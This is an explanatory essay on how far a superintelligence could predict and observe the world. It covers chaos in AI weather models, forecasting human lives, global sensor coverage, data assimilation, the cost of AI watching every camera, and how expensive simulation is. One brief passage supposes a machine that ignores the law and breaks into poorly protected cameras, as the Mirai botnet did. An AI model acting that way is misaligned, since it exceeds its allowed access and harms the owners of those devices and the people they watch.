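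In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the training data. The records leave out small, fast motions, so the models never learn how errors grow in them. To test this, they used equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small eddies. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different portions of the data. Networks trained on all the data developed something like a butterfly effect. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, did not, but their forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

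Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its developers trained separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version alone, tiny errors grew quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, which may explain part of the drop. The experiment with identical networks is better evidence that coarse-graining itself helps.

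For a world model, this means that leaving out details can improve a forecast of the large patterns, because the model learns the average effect of small eddies without copying their errors. It also means that an AI model's apparent horizon may come from its simplified training data rather than from the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig found no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors.

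The success of these models is also a reason to be cautious about estimates of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records. That calculation assumed a method that searches past records for a close match to the current weather. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of records turned out to be enough.

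### People and societies

No one has equations for people comparable to those for air. In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic and non-chaotic processes both occur in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies. They also conclude that some things about a person can be predicted far ahead. For example, most people who speak Portuguese today will still speak it in ten years. They report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. They don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies atom-sized differences into different decisions, but they suspect that some important parts of human behaviour are impossible to predict.

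The best-known test of predictions about individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organizers gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also supplied some of the results from age 15 and asked the researchers to predict the rest. The six outcomes to be predicted included school grades, material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

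The organizers received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four pieces of information did nearly as well.

These results don't show that human lives are chaotic. The survey stopped at age nine, so it contained nothing about a parent who fell ill when the child was twelve. It also missed things that nobody thought to ask about. With three times as many variables as families, even a good method would struggle to separate real patterns from coincidences. A system with medical, financial and phone records for millions of families might do much better, though how much better is unknown.

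More data would help show whether missing information or chaos limits a forecast. A new kind of record could suddenly make the forecast much better if information is missing, but if the system is chaotic, even very large gains in precision will extend the forecast by only a small, fixed amount of time.

Forecasts can also fail because people react to them. Suppose that 1,000 drivers would normally use a bridge, but one driver goes another way for every two cars in a published forecast. If a traffic app predicts 1,000 cars, only 500 will come. The forecast is badly wrong even though the app has perfect data and there is no chaos. A forecast of about 667 would come true, because it would keep about 333 drivers away. A forecaster who understands people's reactions can sometimes find a number like this. It is harder when people change their reactions on purpose, as opponents in a war or traders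 in a market do. Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem until someone acts on it.

Forecasts of public events give a more direct comparison between people and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that have not yet happened. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved greatly since that comparison, so the gap may already have closed. Matching the best humans would not show how close either group is to the best possible score.

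### What stays predictable

Forecasters can often give reliable odds even when they are looking too far ahead to predict exact outcomes. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer there in July than in January. The temperature difference depends on sunlight, which follows a regular cycle, and hardly at all on today's clouds. Climate scientists likewise estimate how long-run averages will change as greenhouse gases build up, without predicting individual storms.

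Weather services calculate odds by running many forecasts, typically about 50, from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is less predictable when the results scatter widely. Palmer describes how aid agencies, which once waited for a disaster before sending supplies, now choose a probability in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast exceeds it. This can save lives even if some of the storms never arrive.

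Other systems are predictable because they are stable. Their λ is negative, so errors shrink over time. A cup of coffee will be at room temperature tomorrow morning whether it starts at 70°C or 90°C, so a forecaster doesn't need to measure its starting temperature.

Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems are predictable, and they think a superintelligence might calculate them better than people can. But they describe two situations in which even statistical prediction fails. In non-stationary chaos, the odds change unpredictably, so past records describe a pattern that no longer exists. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on its starting state. A forecaster who doesn't know that state well enough can't tell which set of odds applies.

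Heninger and Johnson think chaos could make a brain much harder to simulate. Modellers would like to replace each neuron with a few summary numbers. If the neuron's behaviour is chaotic in one of these two ways, no such summary may be good enough, and they would have to model its proteins, or perhaps its atoms. Some patterns can remain predictable despite the chaos, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find others that people have missed, but Heninger and Johnson argue that it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

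### Steering a chaotic system

All these limits apply to someone who watches a system without intervening. Heninger notes that professional pinball players rarely try to predict a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. He concludes that chaos still limits their skill, since they have to avoid the chaotic parts of the table. But chaos may not limit their scores, because a player who keeps the ball out of those parts can go on scoring without predicting how it would bounce there.

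Frequent correction can keep the ball on course even among the discs. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it just as accurately after each bounce. The error grows fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the machine reduces it again. The machine can keep the ball on its planned path for a thousand bounces, although without the nudges it could have predicted no more than three or four. Fusion researchers hold a turbulent plasma in place in the same way, with computers that adjust magnetic fields thousands of times a second.

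Some chaotic systems can be stabilized without measuring or predicting their motion. A double pendulum, which is two rods joined end to end, swings and flips chaotically after a hard push. If a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, the normally unstable upright position becomes stable, and both rods return to it after a small disturbance.

Steering a system requires pushing it hard enough and often enough, which a fast computer cannot do by itself. It also requires some prediction, since whoever chooses a push has to know roughly what it will do. A single nudge meant to turn a hurricane away from a city a month later would fail for the same reason as a month-long forecast. Repeated nudges would require forecasts only as far as the next correction. The atmosphere is sensitive enough that it might respond to small nudges, but nobody has yet steered a hurricane.

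## How much of the world sensors can cover

Keeping a pinball on its planned path requires a new measurement after every bounce, and forecasting requires measurements too. A superintelligence would start with the tens of billions of instruments people have already installed. These are unevenly spread, and most measure only one or two things.

### Instruments already in use

The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, from electricity meters to factory machines. Saunders (2026) puts the number at just over 4 billion for the same year, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a device. Many of these devices observe very little. Transforma Insights expects electronic shelf labels, which mainly display prices, to be among the most common connected devices by 2035.

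Phones carry better sensors, including cameras, microphones, satellite positioning and motion detectors. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* gives 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2025, though some people have more than one.

ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* puts the number of surveillance cameras worldwide at 765 million in 2022 and forecasts 1.2 billion in 2030. Growth at a constant rate would give about 960 million in 2026. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 million, which would be over 60 percent of the world's cameras if both figures are right.

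Satellites photograph the whole planet, but none of them does so both often and in fine detail.

| Satellites | Width of one pixel on the ground | How often they photograph a given place |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary weather satellites | 500 m to 2 km | Every 10 minutes |
| Europe's Sentinel-2 | 10 m | About every 5 days |
| Planet's Dove satellites | 3 to 4 m | About once a day |
| WorldView Legion | About 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day, for chosen places |

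One picture of all the Earth's land with 3-metre pixels contains about 1.7 × 10^13 pixels. With four colour bands at two bytes each, each daily picture would take up about 130 terabytes before compression.

Meteorologists probably have the best-organized sensors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day. About 60 million are available for its forecasts after quality control, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Other sources provide far fewer observations and are less evenly spread. NOAA's *FEBRUARY 2026 GDAS DATA DUMPS (RECEIVED)* (2026) lists about 839,000 non-satellite reports that the US weather service received each day. Aircraft sent 592,000 of them, mostly from busy flight routes.

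### The largest gaps

The deep ocean is the largest gap by volume. Sunlight fades within a few hundred metres of the surface, and most radio waves much sooner, so satellites mainly measure the top layer. Below that, oceanographers rely on about 4,000 drifting Argo floats, roughly one for every Portugal-sized patch of ocean. A standard float dives to 2,000 metres and reports every ten days, but the ocean is about 3,700 metres deep on average.

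People spend most of their time in buildings, where roofs block the view from above and most rooms have no camera. Phones, smart speakers and electricity meters supply some of the missing information. A meter that reports every few seconds can show that someone has switched on a kettle, but not who did it.

Living tissue is even harder to measure. An ordinary MRI scan has a resolution of about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human brain contains tens of thousands of cells. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one such cubic millimetre, with about 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 × 10^15 bytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so mapping it the same way would produce around 1.7 × 10^21 bytes. The team had to cut the tissue into thin slices, so the method can't be used on a living person. Electrodes can record living neurons, but today's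 implants have at most a few thousand electrodes, and the brain has 86 billion neurons.

No instrument measures intentions directly. Messages, searches and purchases give clues, and sometimes they reveal a whole plan. But if a person hasn't decided what to do next week, there is no record of the decision for sensors to detect.

### Optics

A satellite camera can't distinguish objects that are too close together, because light spreads out slightly as it passes through the camera's opening. The smallest separation it can make out on the ground is about

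*d* = 1.22 λ*h*/*D*

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *h* is the satellite's height and *D* is the aperture, the width of its main mirror or lens. For green light (5.5 × 10^-7 metres), a height of 500 kilometres and a mirror one metre wide, *d* is about 34 centimetres. That is enough to count cars. Telling apart the strokes of a letter on a number plate, about a centimetre wide, would take a mirror 34 metres across. The mirror of the James Webb Space Telescope is 6.5 metres across.

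A lower orbit gives sharper images, but the thicker air slows the satellite and it soon falls. At 36,000 kilometres, a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch one region constantly, but a one-metre mirror at that height resolves only 24 metres. Resolving 34 centimetres from there would take a mirror 72 metres wide. Several satellites could in principle act as one large mirror if they held their positions to within a fraction of a wavelength of light.

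A satellite in low orbit passes over a city in a few minutes, so watching everywhere all the time at a resolution of 34 centimetres would take a very large fleet. Clouds would still hide about two-thirds of the planet at any moment. Radar works through cloud and at night, but it doesn't show colour or writing.

### Energy and bandwidth

Small sensors often run on batteries, which limits how much they can send. A Bluetooth radio uses about 10 milliwatts to send a million bits per second, or 10^-8 joules per bit. A coin-sized battery holds about 2,400 joules, enough for 2.4 × 10^11 bits. A thermometer that sends one 32-bit reading a minute would take thousands of years to send that many bits, so its lifetime depends on the power it draws while idle and how the battery ages. Video at 2 million bits per second, sent just as efficiently, would drain the same battery in about 33 hours.

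More precise measurements also take more energy. Averaging repeated readings reduces random error only by the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. Reducing it a thousandfold takes about a million times as many, and in a chaotic system that extends the forecast by only ten times the period in which errors double.

Networks also have to carry the sensors' readings. If each of a billion cameras sent ordinary video at 2 million bits per second, the total would be 2 × 10^15 bits per second. That is about three times the traffic on the world's mobile networks, which TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report 2026* (2026) puts at 210 exabytes (2.1 × 10^20 bytes) a month. Most cameras don't need mobile networks, because 89 percent of them have fixed-line connections, according to ABI Research, but phones mostly do. The average smartphone uses 22 gigabytes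 of mobile data a month, and streaming its camera nonstop would use about 660. Ericsson reports that mobile traffic grew 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about twelve years.

Sending less data is easier than building more network capacity. If a billion cameras each sent one compressed 100-kilobyte picture every ten seconds, the total would be about an eighth of today's mobile traffic.

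Older projections of sensors and data were much higher. In its 2021 Decadal Plan, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research group, projected about 45 trillion sensors by 2032, producing more than 10^27 bytes a year. Recent counts and forecasts are a better guide. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports a forecast of 39 billion connected devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035. Even with a hundred sensors each, 50 billion devices would contain only 5 trillion sensors.

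The projected data volume is about 400,000 times what mobile networks now carry in a year. But most raw readings never leave the device that makes them. A phone's motion detector takes many readings a second, but the phone may keep only a step count. The Decadal Plan called for hardware that would cut sensor data by a factor of about 100,000 near the source, which would leave about four times today's mobile traffic.

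### Upkeep and access

Sensors drift, break and lose power. In January 2026 the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF stopped using one channel of a temperature instrument on the Metop-C satellite because its readings were getting noisier. ECMWF's log for late 2025 lists an outage of about six weeks in data from Himawari-9, a Japanese weather satellite. An older satellite, Himawari-8, was available during the outage, but most sensors have no such backup.

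The difficulty on the ground is the number of devices. GSMA's *Global IoT connectivity must prove it can scale reliably* (2026) says connected devices need remote updates and years of security support. If the average device lasts five years, keeping 21.1 billion running means replacing about 12 million a day.

Most sensors also belong to somebody. Shops own about a fifth of all surveillance cameras, according to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*, and many keep the footage on a recorder in a back room. The law limits access to data less than people may expect. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that the US Constitution's protection against searches does not cover data people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. He says the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant.

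A machine that ignored the law could break into many poorly protected sensors. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Breaking in would not extend coverage to places without sensors, such as most of the Pacific floor.

### How data assimilation fills the gaps

Weather centres have far fewer measurements than unknowns. ECMWF's main model divides the air into nearly 900 million cells, each about 9 kilometres wide, on 137 levels. With six numbers per cell, the model has about 5 billion unknowns, or more than 80 for every usable observation in a day. Many observations also overlap.

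Data assimilation means combining measurements with a model's forecast to estimate the present state. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Run the model forward a few hours from the last estimate of the atmosphere. The result is the first guess.
2. Calculate what each instrument would have recorded if the first guess were right. Satellites measure radiation rather than temperature, so for them this means calculating the radiation that the guessed air would give off.
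3. Compare those values with the real measurements, and discard readings that look faulty.
4. Adjust the estimate to fit both the first guess and the measurements, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.
5. Start the new forecast from the adjusted estimate, and use its first few hours as the next first guess.

Suppose the forecast for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the town's thermometer reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The best weight for the thermometer is 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4°C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than the forecast's or the thermometer's.

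A second town nearby has no thermometer, and the model's first guess there is 9°C. Past forecasts show that when the model is too cold in one town, it is usually too cold in the other, with a correlation of 0.6. The second town's estimate is therefore raised by 1.4 degrees, which is 0.6 of the first town's correction, to 10.4°C. The typical error there falls from 2 degrees to 1.7.

ECMWF has used a version called 4D-Var since 1997, which also takes account of when each measurement was made. In simplified form, it looks for the starting state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

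*J*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*_b)²/σ_b² + Σ (*y*_i − *H*_i(*x*))²/σ_i²

Here *x*_b is the first guess, *y*_i is a measurement, and *H*_i(*x*) is what the instrument would have recorded if the weather had developed from *x*. Each σ is a typical error. In the real calculation, *x* is a list of billions of numbers, and a huge table of correlations replaces σ_b². For the town with the thermometer, the formula gives 12.4°C.

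Comparing a weather model with measurements over time lets measurements of one quantity correct the estimate of another. If a satellite records a patch of moist air moving east faster than the model predicted, the model can match the patch's path only with stronger winds, so the moisture measurements correct the wind estimate. The model also carries information from place to place. A balloon launched in Canada today improves tomorrow's estimate over the Atlantic, because the air it measured will have moved there.

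AI forecasting has not removed the need for data assimilation. Dance (2025) notes that ECMWF's AI model beats leading physics-based models on several measures but still starts from a state estimated by data assimilation. Modigliani and colleagues describe an experimental system designed to forecast directly from observations. To succeed, its neural network would itself have to learn how measurements in one place relate to conditions elsewhere.

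New instruments still improve weather forecasts. Satellites now supply more than 95 percent of the observations that weather models take in, and they have helped cut errors in one-day forecasts by 64 percent, according to AlphaGalileo's *At 40, EUMETSAT leads the next generation of Europe's weather and climate*. Wind is still a gap in the data. Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds with a laser for four years, showed that more wind data would improve forecasts. King (2026) reports in *ECMWF adds cloud radar data into global forecasting system in world first* that in June 2026 ECMWF became the first centre to use cloud radar from space in its everyday forecasts.

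Data assimilation works so well for air because neighbouring parcels of air push on each other in ways that physicists can calculate. Much of the ocean behaves similarly, so a few thousand floats provide more information than their number suggests. Even indoors, the temperature of one bedroom is a reasonable guide to the temperature next door. But no assimilation method could reconstruct a conversation from one in the next room, because the second reveals almost nothing about the first.

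### Compressing a year of satellite images

Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in 2025, uses relationships between measurements to summarize what satellites recorded about each piece of land over a year. Its inputs include ordinary images, radar, laser measurements of height, and climate data. A neural network compresses these into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of ground. During training, the system has to reconstruct the original measurements from the 64 numbers, so the numbers must retain the information most useful for describing the place.

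The Earth has about 1.5 × 10^12 such squares of land. At one byte per number, summarizing them all for one year takes about 95 terabytes. Google DeepMind reported that the summaries took up a sixteenth of the space of those from other AI systems it tested. On mapping tasks such as identifying crops, AlphaEarth's error rate was on average 24 percent lower than the alternatives'.

The summaries reduce how much data people need to collect on the ground. A researcher who has visited a few hundred fields can label their crops, then use the 64 numbers to find similar fields across a whole country. But the summaries can't show where a car was parked on a particular day, because each one covers a full year and a car fills only about a tenth of a 10-metre square. That would require a different sensor, such as a street camera.

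### What it would cost to watch every camera

Until recently, watching surveillance footage took more people than any government could hire. Older video analysis software could detect only a narrow set of objects and often worked badly, according to Jay Stanley, who studies surveillance at the American Civil Liberties Union. He thinks language models that also process images are changing this. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how people can now ask ordinary questions about footage and get answers.

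Models charge by the token, a small piece of text or image. The yearly cost of having a model inspect every camera in a country is therefore

cameras × frames per year × tokens per frame × price per token

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames:

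10^8 × 3.15 × 10^6 × 10^3 × $10^-7 ≈ $32 billion

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He gives no source for the number of cameras, but the cost is proportional to it. The number of tokens is easier to check. In *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, mithils3 writes that Google's Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default and uses 258 tokens per frame. The table uses those values, the camera counts above and Patel's price.

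| Cameras | One frame every | Tokens per frame | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 100 million (Patel's version) | 10 seconds | 1,000 | $32 billion |
| United States, 100 million | 10 seconds | 258 | $8 billion |
| United States, 100 million | 1 second | 258 | $81 billion |
| China, 600 million | 10 seconds | 258 | $49 billion |
| World, 960 million | 10 seconds | 258 | $78 billion |

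The US government spent a little over $100 billion on intelligence in 2024, so a rich government could already afford several of these versions. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year, which would bring his $30 billion figure down to $300 million in two years. Even if the price fell only threefold a year, it would be about $400 million after four years.

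The cheap versions miss a lot. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres between frames taken ten seconds apart. Gemini's 258 tokens per frame are meant for summarizing footage and may not capture a distant face or number plate. If keeping the detail of a high-definition frame took six times as many tokens, the $8 billion version would cost $49 billion.

The table also leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras, writing the model's answers and acting on them. At one frame every ten seconds, 100 million cameras produce 8.6 × 10^11 frames a day. A model that raised a false alarm on one frame in a million would still raise more than 800,000 a day. A government searching for one known person could tolerate many more mistakes than one sending the police to every alarm.

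On these figures, the price of AI is no longer the main obstacle to watching public places. Access to cameras and network connections are probably bigger obstacles, and places without cameras can't be watched this way.

### How much a machine could infer from a few observations

A more intelligent system might need fewer sensors because it could learn more from each one. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the source of his claim about the webcam and the apple. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that sends the Earth one bit a second. They send 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half, then stop. An ordinary 640 by 480 pixel colour webcam image contains more bits than that before compression.

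The humans in the story are much cleverer than we are, and they have ten years to think before the next picture arrives. Physicists work out that the first picture shows objects in a space with five dimensions. They learn from the second that the objects move, and they use the third to correct their equations for the motion. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expected. The senders are slow-witted aliens running a simulation that contains the Earth, and people eventually learn enough about them to escape their control.

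The point of the story is that even Einstein fell far short of making full use of what he observed. Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Even at that limit, 33 well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion.

Real data about people can come close to this. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. An AI system with such records could identify many people by matching a few sightings of each person to one phone, even though the records contain no names.

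titotal, who works in computational physics, replies that more frames soon stop helping. Two frames of a turning apple might reveal that the world has three dimensions, and three might reveal that things can accelerate. But the 2,001st frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A very sharp camera with its lens cap on produces millions of bits and no information about the room.

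The laws of gravity are a hard case because the attraction between everyday objects is so small. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, a million times more, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

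A falling apple also has too many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. The image might not show a real apple. titotal illustrated the argument with computer-generated pictures of an apple and grass, made with software that didn't include general relativity.

The two sides disagree partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that the machine would have general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps not its favourite one. titotal tests the stronger claim that it would think Newton's law of gravity highly likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because Einstein developed general relativity partly from the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and a machine that considered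 the spaceship would be thinking along similar lines. But titotal seems right that the frames couldn't show which theory was true. Astronomers settled that with precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun.

An AI system with internet access could read about relativity instead of deducing it. It would still have to infer particular facts that nobody has published, such as which of two suppliers a factory manager prefers or where a submarine is. One limit on Yudkowsky's own list is that a bit of data gives no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The manager's emails may contain enough clues for a good guess. A submarine that leaves no detectable trace at the surface could be almost anywhere its fuel and speed allow, and a cleverer analysis of the same satellite images wouldn't narrow the search.

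## How many operations a simulation needs

Once sensors have supplied a starting state, a computer has to calculate what happens next. For the room temperatures in the imagined city, the number of operations was the number of rooms, times the number of time steps, times the operations per room in each step. Many simulations follow the same formula, but they differ in how fast the total grows as modellers add detail. Making the cells in a simulation of air ten times narrower requires at least a thousand times more operations. An exact calculation of how electrons behave soon becomes impossible on any computer, and nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs.

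### Smaller boxes of air

Halving the width of a weather model's grid cells quadruples the number of columns and requires shorter time steps. A jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second crosses a one-kilometre cell in ten seconds. If the steps are much longer than that, air skips over whole cells, and in most models the errors then grow until the program crashes. Halving the cell width therefore means halving the time step too, so the number of operations grows 4 × 2 = 8 times, or 16 times if the modellers also halve the height of the cells.

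Real models follow this rule fairly closely. In *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025) timed a French model of the global atmosphere at grid spacings from 25 kilometres down to 1.3. Going from 2.6 kilometres to 1.3 multiplied the processor time for each simulated day by about nine. Over the whole range, processor time rose about 5,000-fold, compared with about 7,000-fold under the rule. They used 72 vertical levels at every grid spacing for practical reasons, although they note that the vertical spacing should ideally shrink too.

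Going from one kilometre to one metre makes the cells 1,000 times narrower:

- with the same levels: 1,000² × 1,000 = 10^9 times the work
- with levels 1,000 times finer too: 1,000³ × 1,000 = 10^12 times the work

### The largest runs so far

That calculation starts from a simulation that is already close to the limit of what existing machines can do. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran the ICON model at a grid spacing of 1.25 kilometres on two of the world's largest supercomputers. The model included the air, land, plants and ocean, and the carbon that moves between them. It had about 5 × 10^10 cells and used ten-second time steps.

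| Supercomputer | Chips used | Simulated days per real day | Power limit of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps (Switzerland) | 8,192 | 91.8 | 5.4 megawatts |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 20,480 | 145.7 | 13.9 megawatts |

JUPITER took about ten minutes per simulated day. It used 2.5 times as many chips as Alps but ran only 1.6 times as fast. When modellers spread the same grid over more chips, each chip has fewer cells to work on but still has to exchange data with the others.

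The number of operations is harder to estimate. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), a ranking of supercomputers, lists JUPITER at 10^18 FLOP/s and 15.8 megawatts on a standard test. Ten minutes at that speed would be 6 × 10^20 FLOP. ICON probably did far less arithmetic than that, because the chips running it spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. A count of operations can therefore make a weather simulation look easier to run than it is.

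The test also covered only three simulated hours, and the timing left out the start-up. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SD3*, criticize such runs for showing little about whether a model can work reliably for years. Their own model has produced ten-day forecasts twice a day since 2021, on a grid that averages 6 kilometres worldwide and narrows to 2.5 over China. In a separate speed test at 1.5 kilometres, it simulated 205.7 days per day on 24,576 chips. That beats ICON's figure, but the model used a coarser grid and simulated less of the ocean. Under the rule of eight, it would manage about 119 days per day at 1.25 kilometres on the same machine.

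At a spacing of one metre, JUPITER would take about 37,000 years to simulate one day with the present number of levels, and 46 million years with finer levels. Even with the present levels, 13 million JUPITERs would only just keep up with the real weather, and a forecast has to run faster than that.

Such a grid would add little to a weather forecast, because by Lorenz's estimate individual cumulus clouds become unpredictable after about an hour. Climate scientists have a better reason to want finer grids, because low clouds over the ocean reflect a lot of sunlight and the air motions that form them are only tens of metres across. CliMA (2017), a group of climate modellers, estimated that no global model would resolve these clouds before the 2060s, even if computers kept improving exponentially. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin add that models represent a feature well only when it is 4 to 10 grid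 cells wide, so these air motions would need cells of ten metres or less. Shrinking the cells from 1.25 kilometres to ten metres multiplies the number of operations by 2 million to 240 million.

*Low-Level Cloud Loss Amplifies Global Warming* describes how researchers at Caltech and Google studied clouds without a global grid. They picked 500 random places in the tropical Pacific and simulated a small patch of air at each one in fine detail. They repeated this for four months of the year and several possible climates, running more than 7,000 simulations in all. Warmer seas led to fewer low clouds, which would cause further warming. A random sample was enough because the researchers wanted to know how clouds respond on average. It would not help someone predict whether a particular cloud will shade a particular solar farm.

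### The exact equation for electrons

Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation for electrons in ordinary matter, since 1926. In principle it gives the colour, strength and chemical behaviour of almost any material. It is hard to solve because the quantum state of a group of electrons needs a number for every possible arrangement of the whole group. By comparison, six numbers describe a moving air molecule well enough for most purposes.

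In a 2023 essay, titotal worked out how long that list would be for table salt. Suppose each electron can be at any of 10 points along each of three directions, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need 1,000 × 1,000, and *N* electrons need 1,000^*N*. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, so the list has 10^84 entries. This count treats the electrons as distinguishable, which they aren't. Correcting for this greatly shortens the list, but it would still have more entries than the Earth has atoms.

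Chemists can shorten the list further by allowing the electrons only a limited set of orbitals, which are patterns an electron can occupy around the atoms. *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) discusses a calculation for propane with 26 electrons in 23 orbitals. Thirteen of the electrons have one spin and 13 have the other. Each group can fill the orbitals in 1,144,066 ways, so the two groups together have 1,144,066², or about 1.3 × 10^12, possible arrangements. A molecule with twice as many electrons and orbitals would have about 3 × 10^25.

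The largest calculation of this kind as of 2025 handled more than 10^15 arrangements to describe one magnesium atom. It took 8.6 hours on 1,500 linked computers, according to *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025).

Most of those arrangements hardly affect the result. Loos and colleagues used a method that searches for the important ones and leaves out the rest. They calculated nearly the exact energy of propane with a fraction of the computation. This makes slightly larger molecules practical to simulate, but nobody has made the method work for a whole solar panel.

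### Approximations and the band gap

For larger systems, physicists usually avoid listing every joint arrangement of the electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) instead calculates the density of electrons at each point in space, in time that typically grows as *N*³. But DFT needs a formula for how the electrons affect each other, and nobody has an exact one that is practical to use. The simplest common approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud. A more accurate method, GW, calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken the repulsion between any two, and its running time grows roughly as *N*⁴.

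titotal illustrated the difference with a 128-core computer that needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons. The example ignores other differences between the two methods.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods avoid exponential growth, yet 10,000 electrons is still a tiny speck of matter.

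titotal then asked how accurately such methods predict the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and silicon's is about 1.1. LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In the 2006 comparison titotal used, a fast version of GW sometimes missed by 20 percent or more. The best version was still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error below 1 percent for an arbitrary new material, however long the user was willing to wait.

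That conclusion still holds for the methods physicists have tested since. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of GW with measurements. The most accurate version was off by an average of about 0.3 eV, while 1 percent of silicon's band gap is 0.01 eV. The researchers had hoped to test 472 materials, but the most accurate version needed so much computation that they could use it only on materials whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and they got results for 101. The whole project used several million processor hours.

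Some of the error was in the measurements. For beryllium selenide, the experiment in the data set gave 5.5 eV and the calculation gave 3.98 eV. A later experiment found 3.8 eV, and Großmann and colleagues think the first experiment measured a different gap in the same material. Luck also contributed to some of the successes. The calculation for diamond came within 3 percent only because the error from ignoring the atoms' vibration nearly cancelled another error.

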